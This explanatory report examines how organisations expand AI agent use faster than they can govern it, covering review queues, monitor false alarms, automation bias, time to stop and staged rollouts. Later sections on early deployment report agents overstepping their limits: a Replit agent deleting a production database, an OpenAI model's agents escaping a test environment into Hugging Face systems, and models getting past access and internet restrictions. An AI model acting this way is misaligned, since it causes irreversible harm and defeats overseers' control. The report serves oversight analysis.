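# Speed, scale and safety when organisations expand AI use faster than they can govern it

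## What governance capacity is and how it falls behind AI use

AI governance within an organisation is the work of listing its AI systems, deciding what each may do, monitoring them, and stopping them when they go wrong. Many organisations now add AI systems faster than they add the people and tools for that work. The gap matters more as companies move from chatbots, which produce text for a person to read, to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks through tools with limited human input. An agent can send a payment to the wrong account, while a chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to what it writes. Managers, engineers and researchers disagree about how fast an organisation should expand its use of AI while its governance lags.

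An invented insurance company starts January with five AI agents that sort incoming claims and four people who review their work. Each agent takes about 40 actions a day, 200 in all. One reviewer can carefully check about 100 actions a day, so the team can check them all with time to spare. During the year, dozens of managers in other departments each add a few useful agents by copying the claims agent, changing its instructions and connecting it to their own systems. Nobody at the company decides to weaken oversight, but by December 500 agents are taking 20,000 actions a day, and the four reviewers can check only 400 of them, or 2%. The reviewers could not have kept up with approving new agents either. At two working days each, the 495 approvals would take 990 days, and four people work a total of about 880 days a year.

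### Speed, scale and safety

Speed here means deployment pace, the rate at which an organisation adds AI uses, users, actions or permissions. The insurer added about 41 agents a month. Scale means the number of actions, people and systems its AI affects. Safety means how often and how badly things go wrong.

Speed, scale and safety often change together, but each can change alone. The insurer could add ten agents a week but keep them all in a test system that affects no customers, so speed would be high and scale almost zero. It could also add no agents for a year and still see scale rise, because a storm sends ten times the usual number of claims through the agents it already has. Safety can fall while speed and scale stay the same, for instance when a supplier updates the underlying model and the agents start to misread one type of claim. It can also improve without a change in either,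 if the company caps the payment an agent may make without a signature.

A safety figure also needs a stated unit, such as errors per action or errors per day. Suppose the insurer's agents got 1% of actions wrong in January and only 0.2% in December. They became five times more reliable per action, but they took a hundred times as many actions, so errors rose from two a day to 40. A manager who looks only at the error rate will call December the safer month and miss that increase.

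### The six functions

Governance capacity is the amount of AI activity an organisation can inventory, approve, monitor, escalate, stop and repair in a given time, at a stated quality. The quality standard matters because the insurer's four reviewers could approve all 495 new agents in a week if they only had to tick a box for each one.

Governance starts with an inventory of which AI systems exist, who owns each one and what it can access, because nobody can monitor or stop an agent they do not know about. One AI leader interviewed for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) described discovering that the organisation had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 people responsible for data or AI programmes,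 in which 21.1% did not know whether colleagues were using unsanctioned tools to build agents.

Approval is the decision to let a system run with a particular set of permissions. Organisations often skip it. Technology executives polled for EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight.

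Monitoring means recording what the systems do and noticing when something is wrong. It takes more labour than many companies plan for. A former telecommunications executive told Deloitte that his company had expected agents to automate jobs, but found that its existing staff would have more work at first. They would have to watch the agents' output and step in when an agent needed a human decision.

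Escalation passes a flagged case to a person with the authority to decide on it or stop the system. Granting that authority is the hard part. In EY's poll, 50% of respondents said their governance or ethics leaders could independently halt an important AI project that failed safety or ethical standards, while 42% said a halt needed approval from the board or the chief executive. A company in the second group may detect a problem in minutes but have to wait for that approval before it can halt the project.

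Stopping and repair cover shutting a system down and the work that follows, such as reversing payments, restoring records and telling the people affected. IBM (2026) defined an incident as any unintended or harmful event involving an agent that a human had to correct. The organisations it surveyed averaged 54 incidents a year, of which 17%, or about nine, took more than four hours to contain. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports research by the software company Optro, which found that nearly 30% of organisations had never tested how they would handle a failure of their agents.

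Learning from incidents is the easiest function to leave out. Someone has to find the cause of a failure and then change the permissions, tests or training that allowed it, in every system that shares the weakness. At the insurer, hundreds of agents descend from one template, so a single diagnosis could fix them all, but they would all keep the fault if nobody found its cause. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) scores companies' governance of agents on seven features: ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before deployment, rollback procedures and formal governance frameworks. These correspond well to the other functions, but none is explicitly about learning from incidents.

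Strength in one governance function does not make up for weakness in another. A company that approves agents carefully will still suffer long incidents if it cannot switch them off, and a fast off-switch is of little use if nobody notices the fault. In practice, a company can therefore expand AI use safely only until the first of these functions reaches its capacity. The IBM Institute for Business Value's rule of thumb for production systems is that no agent is deployed unless it is "registered, owned, observable, and stoppable".

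### Why AI use grows faster

Organisations expand AI use through configuration. An employee can add an agent in an afternoon by copying an existing one, rewriting its instructions and granting it access to a system. Later copies take less effort than the first.

Most governance functions grow by hiring and training. To add an approver, the insurer must find someone who understands both claims handling and how agents fail, give that person the standing to refuse a senior colleague, and let them see enough cases to develop judgement. The tenth approver costs about as much as the first and takes about as long to train. Escalation is even harder to expand, because only a limited number of people in a company may make costly decisions.

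Deloitte's figures on preparedness fit this account. The share of leaders who called their organisation highly prepared in risk and governance rose by six percentage points in a year, to 30%, while the share who said so about talent fell to 20%. Deloitte suggests that risk and governance improved because they depend mainly on executive decisions and policy writing. If so, companies have been adding the parts of governance that can be produced quickly, but have made less progress in preparing the people who would carry them out.

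The volume of decisions makes the mismatch worse. The companies in the IBM Institute for Business Value's study expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, which the institute estimates will mean hundreds of thousands of autonomous decisions a day. At one minute per decision, checking 300,000 would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. Most decisions will be trivial and no company needs to check them all, but a company that relies on people has to choose a small sample, and reviewers with too large a queue tend to check late or not at all.

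Some governance work can also be expanded by configuring software, which can keep a register of agents, log their actions, block forbidden transactions and cut off an agent's access. Setting the thresholds, judging unusual cases and repairing damage is still mostly done by people. It is still unclear how much of the gap software can close, and the companies that sell it have a financial interest in the answer.

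### What organisations report

Deloitte, IBM, EY and the governance-software company OneTrust have run large surveys on whether governance is keeping up with AI use. OneTrust asked about agents in particular, and Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports the results.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
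| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders, director level and above, in 24 countries, all at organisations already using AI daily; August to September 2025 | "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" | At least moderate use: 23% now, 74% expected in two years |
| Deloitte | The same leaders | Having a "mature" model for governing autonomous agents | 21% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies; January to April 2026 | AI adoption is outpacing current governance capabilities | 77% |
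| EY | 500 leaders, director level and above, at US technology companies with at least 5,000 staff; 30 January to 17 February 2026 | AI adoption is outpacing the ability to manage the business risks | 78% |
| OneTrust, in Help Net Security | Sample size and dates not given; 2026 report | Encouraging staff to use AI agents | 47% with controls in place, 40% while controls are still developing |

Deloitte's figure of 74% is a forecast of more extensive use of agentic AI within two years, made by people who run or influence AI programmes. The question was about the extent of use, and the 74% includes companies that already used agents. Deloitte's summary, however, describes it as the share of companies that plan to deploy agentic AI in that period, which sounds like a count of new adopters. IBM and EY do not give the survey question alongside their findings, so a reader cannot tell whether respondents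 chose "outpacing" from a balanced set of answers or agreed with a statement put to them.

"Mature" is a bigger problem, because Deloitte reports the 21% without defining the word. A later Deloitte article says mature governance would include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. Those criteria are sensible, but nothing indicates that respondents measured themselves against them. Other surveys produced similar figures. Help Net Security reports that 17% of respondents to OneTrust's survey put themselves at the top level, where governance is part of the design and enables innovation. MSP Channel's *AI governance lags behind rapid adoption* describes a study by the software company OpenText and the Ponemon Institute in which 20% of enterprises had reached "full AI maturity", defined as both using AI in cybersecurity and carrying out risk assessments.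 The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that about a fifth of companies govern AI well, and their closeness may be chance.

The results also depend on who answers. EY polled only large US technology companies, which are not typical. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey* (2026) found that 81% of technology firms were scaling or fully integrating agentic AI, compared with 38% of firms across all industries. EY also defined "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human capability. That is closer to artificial general intelligence than to the agents that sort insurance claims, so its respondents may have had something other than such agents in mind. In the Optro research that Khaleej Times reports, by contrast, 58% of business leaders believed their controls were keeping pace with adoption, although only 18% of organisations had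 active measures to reduce the risks. IBM's respondents were technology chiefs, two-thirds of whom said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. They have more reason than most to think adoption has outpaced governance, but they may also be better placed to know.

Many of the sponsors sell a remedy. IBM sells cloud, AI and consulting services, Deloitte and EY advise companies on risk, and AvePoint sells data-governance software. Channel Insider's *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance* describes how OneTrust published the previous year's edition of its survey together with product announcements. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they do influence which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, so the arithmetic needs checking. For example, IBM Institute for Business Value expects the number of agents to grow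 by 38% overall but by at least 60% in every region. A total cannot grow more slowly than all of its parts, so the two figures must have been calculated differently.

The most serious weakness is in how organisations assess themselves. In AvePoint's survey, more than four in five respondents said they were very or extremely confident that their organisation could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" reported at least one AI-related incident of unauthorised data access in the past year. On these figures, roughly 56% of all respondents were confident in their organisation's protection despite an incident in the past year.

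AvePoint's data do not support its further suggestion that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. The report gives no incident rate for the less confident respondents, who may have had more incidents, and among the confident respondents, the surer group had fewer. Some respondents may also have had an incident, fixed the cause and become confident for good reason. Incident counts also depend on monitoring, because an organisation that watches its agents closely will find more failures than one that does not. The AvePoint figures do establish that a manager's confidence is poor evidence that the controls work, and the same applies to the managers who told Deloitte that their governance was mature.

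A direct measurement of how far governance lags behind AI use would compare the agents on a company's register with those in its network logs, calculate the share of actions that anyone examined, and time how long staff took to halt a faulty system in a drill. The surveys contain little of this data. They are decent evidence that many senior people at large companies believe governance is behind, but weak evidence of how far behind it is or how much harm results.

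People who agree that the gap is real still disagree about pace. Some argue that organisations should deploy early and learn from use, since many failures only show up in real work and waiting has its own drawbacks. Others would let AI use expand only as fast as an organisation can show that its controls work at the new scale. A third view is that people should keep some kinds of authority entirely, however good the controls become.

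## How review and escalation become overloaded

Supporters of all three views accept that a person can examine only so many cases a day, and that delays lengthen and reviewers begin to take shortcuts before the caseload reaches that limit. An organisation has reached oversight saturation when its AI systems produce more activity than reviewers can examine properly, so that review is late, shallow or absent.

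### Review as a queue

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the delay. If cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one reviewer can clear them at an average rate μ, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(μ − λ). The table applies this formula to a reviewer who can clear 100 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 4.8 minutes.

| Cases arriving per day (λ) | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of undecided cases |
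|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | One full working day | 99 |
| 120 | No stable average | Grows by 20 a day |

For a reviewer who can handle 100 cases a day, going from 80 cases to 95 adds 19% to the workload and quadruples the delay. Adding another four cases a day then multiplies the delay by five. The delay grows this quickly because the reviewer has less spare time to catch up. If 20 extra cases arrive together, a reviewer who normally gets 80 cases a day can clear them in about a day, while one who gets 99 needs about 20 working days. Leaving a reviewer idle for a fifth of the day keeps the delay short, though it may look like a waste of money.

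The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the reviewer takes cases in order and works at the same pace however long the queue gets. It also gives a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty and receives 99 cases a day needs hundreds of working days to approach its eight-hour average. A team can therefore run too close to its limit for months and see only tolerable delays. Several reviewers who share one queue handle bursts of cases better than reviewers with separate queues, but they are still limited by their combined capacity.

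AI agents often break the assumption that cases arrive independently. Suppose an agent reconciles accounts once a week and sends all 400 of its cases on Monday morning. The average over five days is still 80 a day, but the reviewer doesn't finish until Thursday evening, and the mean delay is about two days instead of 24 minutes. Faults also cause bursts. For instance, the insurer's copied agents may all misread the same new form on the same morning.

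Cases that come back for another review add to the load. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents. Some said they had to review the code again each time they asked an agent to fix something, because the agent might have changed other parts too. If one review in five sends the work back for another attempt, 80 new cases a day become 100 reviews (80 ÷ 0.8), the reviewer's entire capacity.

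Escalation creates another queue with fewer people to serve it. Suppose the reviewer passes one case in ten to a manager who can decide ten a day. When the reviewer receives 80 cases a day, the manager receives eight, which each wait half a working day on average. When the reviewer receives 95, the manager receives 9.5, and the average delay rises to two working days. Both people are then working at 95% of capacity, but the manager's delay is ten times the reviewer's because the manager takes ten times as long to decide each case.

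### False alarms

People cannot read every action, so many companies use an automated monitor that scores each one and flags the suspicious ones for a person to review. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
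| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 54 identifies a harmful action. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. If each person reviews 100 flags a day, the company needs 51 reviewers to keep up, and more to keep delays short.

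If use grows tenfold and the proportions stay the same, the monitor raises 50,900 flags a day, of which 950 are real. The company now needs 509 reviewers. If it keeps its 51, they can read about one flag in ten, and if they choose at random they will find about 95 harmful actions a day. That is as many as before, but the number missed rises from five a day to about 905.

The company could try to make the monitor more selective. To stay at 5,090 flags while still catching 95% of harmful actions, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%. Raising the score at which the monitor flags an action is easy and reduces false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through.

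When agents decide which cases to refer, the reviewers' workload depends on how well each agent's confidence matches its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts should go to a clinician. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At 1,000 audits a day, that difference is 96 reviews, about one full-time reviewer's work. The study covers a single workflow, and its target is undemanding, since nearly a quarter of the audits could still be wrong, but it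 shows that a company can't work out how many reviewers it needs from an agent's accuracy alone.

### How scrutiny declines before the queue grows

The queue model holds μ fixed, but reviewers under pressure can raise it by checking cases less carefully. Suppose 120 cases arrive each day and the reviewer cuts the average check from 4.8 minutes to 3.84. Capacity rises to 125 cases a day and the mean delay settles at 96 minutes, the same as with 95 cases a day and 4.8-minute checks. A manager who watches only the queue will see no growing backlog and may conclude that the team is coping.

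*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern at a mid-sized software company, based on 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

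The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and that the extra pull requests received a quick approval or no human attention. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while total volume tripled, so their number rose about ninefold.

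An approval without comment may reflect a good change rather than a careless review. The company also moved much of the review work to AI tools, which went from covering 19% of pull requests to about 84% by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

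AI review tools may not help reviewers keep up with their workload. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers described a heavier review burden that could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. However, the most overloaded developers may have been the keenest to adopt the tools, which would hide a benefit. Only 9% of those invited to the survey gave usable answers, and people with strong views about review may have been more likely to reply.

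Scrutiny declines partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and stop checking it independently. People are more prone to this when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 100 random actions a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days. A colleague who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time, and it may be weeks before anyone notices. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct this gap. Their article is a perspective piece with no new data, but the arithmetic above supports the argument.

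Asking people to approve more things can also make each approval less reliable, because repeated requests tire them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how constant requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. Some reviewers then disengage from the task altogether.

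Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues saved effort in several ways. They rarely watched agents work. When they reviewed the results, many judged the agent's plan instead of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed. Some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Others adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

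These interviews cannot show how common each habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring and check only the result. A supervisor has much more to examine afterwards when an agent works alone for hours.

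Over time, reviewers may lose the skill that makes their checks useful. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they had not written it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of those who answered the question said code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. Neither study tested whether anyone's ability had declined, so the evidence for loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for shallow review.

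### Experiments on human checks

Controlled experiments can test whether a person improves on an AI system's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared a human alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave input and the human made the final decision, much as in an approval queue.

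The differences here are in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Humans with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. That loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which resemble approve-or-reject decisions. When the human was better alone, the combination beat the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

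In one set of experiments, participants classified photographs of birds and tried to detect fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI system that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. On hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, four points below the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

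The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

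These experiments undermine the idea that a final human decision always makes a system safer. A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent may reject good decisions as well as approve bad ones. But average accuracy counts every error equally, and a company might accept a few unnecessary rejections from a reviewer who prevents one disastrous payment. Neither analysis compared light and heavy workloads, so the evidence that overload makes human checks worse comes mainly from field studies such as the one by He and colleagues.

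### Signs of oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues point out that oversight saturation can set in long before a serious failure gets through. They recommend tracking several measures of review, including the five below. Each can be misleading on its own.

| Measure | What overload does to it | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the approval queue | Rises if reviewers stay careful | Stays low if reviewers rush |
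| Time per approval | Falls as reviewers skim | Falls if cases get simpler or review tools improve |
| Override rate, the share of agents' decisions that reviewers reject or change | Falls as reviewers defer to the agents | Falls if the agents improve |
| Escalation rate | Falls if reviewers stop raising doubtful cases, or rises if they pass on what they have no time to judge | Changes with the rules for escalation |
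| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Falls | Falls if the planted faults become harder to spot |

Suppose a company's review volume doubles while its time per approval and override rate both halve. Either the agents have improved or the reviewers are checking less carefully. A seeded-error test, in which the company plants known faults among the cases, can help show which, because better agents do not make planted faults harder to spot. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what a careful evaluation finds given enough time. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults with ample time but only 11 in a normal week, workload is the likely reason. The test covers only the kinds of fault the company thought to plant.

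The framework recommends a maximum load per reviewer, and some people would use that limit to set how fast AI use may expand. It also proposes that people keep making some decisions themselves to stay engaged and maintain their skills. Reid and colleagues drew on published research and consultations with industry. They give no threshold at which any of these measures should cause alarm, so a company would have to set its own thresholds by recording the measures while its reviewers still have time to spare.

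### Time to stop

While a flagged case waits in the queue, the agent that caused it usually carries on. Time to stop is the delay from a harmful action to its end, and it has three parts:

time to stop = time to flag + time to review + time to intervene

Suppose an online shop's agent issues 120 refunds an hour, day and night, at an average of $50. A change to the order system then causes one refund in five to go to a customer who has returned nothing, so the shop loses $1,200 an hour. A monitor flags the problem after 30 minutes. A reviewer must then confirm it, and how long that takes depends on how busy the reviewer is. After that, it takes another 54 minutes to find a manager authorised to switch off the agent.

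| Cases reaching the reviewer per day | Time to review | Time to stop | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 1.8 hours | 43 | $2,160 |
| 95 | 96 minutes | 3 hours | 72 | $3,600 |
| 99 | 24 hours (one working day plus the night) | 25.4 hours | 610 | $30,480 |

The agent, the fault and the monitor are the same in every row. The loss in the last row is 14 times the loss in the first because the reviewer has 19 more cases a day. The increase is so large partly because the agent works overnight, when the reviewer does not.

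A monitor that worked twice as fast would save the shop 15 minutes, or $300. Letting the reviewer pause the agent in four minutes, without involving a manager, would save 50 minutes, or $1,000. Companies that need board approval for a halt, like some in EY's poll, could lose far more time at this stage. When the reviewer is close to capacity, though, neither a faster monitor nor a faster pause saves as much as moving flags about money to the front of the queue.

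The shop could also pause the agent automatically at every flag, so that the reviewer's delay no longer added to the loss. But only one flag in 54 is real, so most pauses would be unnecessary. Holding only the flagged refund until someone has reviewed it would be less disruptive and would block most of the wrong payments. The shop would lose less money, but some customers with valid claims would have to wait in the reviewer's queue.

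The time it takes to stop an agent matters most when harm builds up gradually, as it does with refunds. Some actions do all their damage at once, so even a fast response comes too late. Reid and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database. For a person to prevent such an action, the company has to require approval before the agent acts, and each request adds to the reviewers' queue.

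## The case for deploying early and learning from use

A company can require approval for an agent's dangerous actions only if it knows which actions are dangerous. People who favour early deployment think that companies often cannot know this in advance, and that the best way to find out is to let the agent do real work on a small scale. OneTrust's survey found that many companies already act this way, though their reasons may differ.

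### Trial and error as a route to safety

The general argument is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how societies, human bodies, plants and animals cope with danger. He opens the book, as quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, with two basic ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". Under trial without error, nobody may try something new until someone has shown that it is safe.

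Wildavsky called the matching strategies anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and resilience, which means coping with unforeseen dangers once they appear and learning from them. In a passage that the blogger marhar (2007) reproduces from *Reason* magazine, he gave a ban on selling certain drugs as an example of anticipation, and an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases as a source of resilience.

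Wildavsky thought that demanding proof beforehand could leave people less safe. A society that permits fewer trials discovers and corrects fewer of its errors. A ban can also push people towards something worse. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* summarises his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a regulator bans it, manufacturers may switch to a substitute they know much less about. Caution also uses money that could buy safety in other ways. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from CEI, a group that campaigns against regulation, Wildavsky argued that richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor. He concluded that a safety rule should at least prevent more deaths than it causes.

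Wildavsky made an exception for some dangers, accepting in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that a society that feared the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

Resilience also requires spare resources. For a company, that means reviewers with time to spare, money to compensate customers, and an older process that still works. The insurer whose four reviewers can check only 2% of its agents' actions has very little of this. A company that deploys quickly and keeps its reviewers fully occupied follows neither of Wildavsky's strategies, because it hasn't predicted the dangers or kept the means to recover from them.

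### Small, reversible changes

Software engineers make a more practical version of the argument. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, makes a well-known case for releasing software in small, frequent steps. The reasoning is simple, but whether teams that do so have fewer failures is an empirical question.

Suppose a team makes 50 changes in three months and one of them is faulty. If the team releases them all together, there are 50 possible causes, or 1,225 possible pairs if the fault appears only when two changes interact. The quickest remedy is to withdraw the whole release, including the 49 good changes. If the team instead releases one change at a time and the fault shows up promptly, the newest change is the most likely cause. If the fault comes from an interaction, the newest change must be one of the pair, so there are at most 49 pairs to check. The engineer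 who wrote the newest change probably also remembers how it works.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI agents. Giving one agent one new permission is a small change, but replacing the model that 500 agents run on can alter how all of them behave in every task, even though it may take only one line of configuration. To keep that change small, the company would have to switch a few agents at a time.

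### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, OpenAI tied this policy to a view of how AI develops. If very powerful AI arrived in one leap, experience with weaker systems would teach developers little, and they should treat those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2. It now expects AI to advance in steps, so that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. On this view, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

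The statement allows exceptions. If a model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI may test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has developed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company saw unwanted behaviour that its tests before deployment had missed, including steps that looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

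OpenAI next replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

The episode is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence on whether the repair worked, because OpenAI published no detection rates and rated the severity of the misses itself. OpenAI also replayed the kind of failure that had inspired the safeguards, which could not show how they would handle a new kind.

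In the month when OpenAI published this account, agents running on one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that by September OpenAI was writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before any major training run that it expected to make a model much more capable. This is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, so OpenAI now combines both strategies.

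Altman still defends learning from use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026) that, at a conference in November 2026, he described the incidents as lessons and said facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe. Wildavsky responded similarly to the breakdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Days afterwards, in *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that it refuted his claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all, and wrote that accidents suggest risk is part of life.

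This reply fits any accident, because it treats every incident as a lesson and never as evidence against the policy. A fairer test is whether the same kind of failure recurs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports the criticisms of David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He pointed to the agents' break-in and to another case in which a model got past restrictions on internet access. The long-running model had also got past limits on its access during internal use. These cases arose in different settings, so OpenAI may have learned the lesson in one place without applying it everywhere else.

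### The argument step by step

The case for a company to deploy early rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can foresee many of the ways an AI system will fail, because they arise from combinations of people, data and software that no test includes.
2. Real use reveals some of these failures.
3. The harm stays small if the company exposes few people and can reverse the change.
4. Delay has victims too.
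5. People learn to govern AI only by doing it.

If all five hold, a company should start early on a small scale and expand as it learns.

The harm caused by delay is easy to overlook. If the insurer's claims agent would cut the average wait for a payment from ten days to four, on 1,000 claims a month, each month of delay adds 6,000 days of waiting. Some of those days fall on people who cannot afford to repair their homes until they are paid. Nobody records those days as an AI incident. Delay may also lead employees to use tools that the company has not approved.

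However, this premise is in tension with the one about small exposure, because if the insurer gives the agent 1% of claims, it saves only 60 of the 6,000 days. The harm from delay is therefore mainly a reason to expand quickly after the first trial, when the company still knows little. The estimate of that harm also assumes that the agent works as well as its supporters hope.

The premise about practice is partly right, since a company that has never handled an agent's failure will probably handle its first one badly. Early deployment builds skill when the people involved have time to study what went wrong, but overloaded reviewers learn little from cases they only skim. Drills and seeded-error tests can also give reviewers practice without putting customers at risk.

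### How a staged rollout works

A company can limit exposure with a staged rollout, which releases a system to a small share of users or tasks and then expands it in steps. Engineers first install the new version alongside the old one, with a switch called a feature flag that determines which version runs for each customer. The company can therefore install the new version before anyone uses it and turn it on later without another installation.

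Next, the engineers turn the flag on for 1% of customers. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. A common method is to convert each customer's account number into an effectively random number from 0 to 99 and give the new version only to those who get 0. The same customer then sees the same version each time.

Software then compares the 1% with a similar group still using the old version. It might track how often each version rejects a request, how much money it pays out and how many customers complain. The data for both groups must cover the same hours, or a holiday or storm could look like an effect of the new version. The engineers decide in advance how large a difference is unacceptable. If the new version stays within that limit for long enough, they widen the release, perhaps to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. Otherwise, they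 turn the flag off and every customer returns to the old version. This is called rollback, and it works only if the company has kept the old version running.

The harm done before anyone notices a fault is:

harm = share exposed × failures per hour at full release × hours to detection

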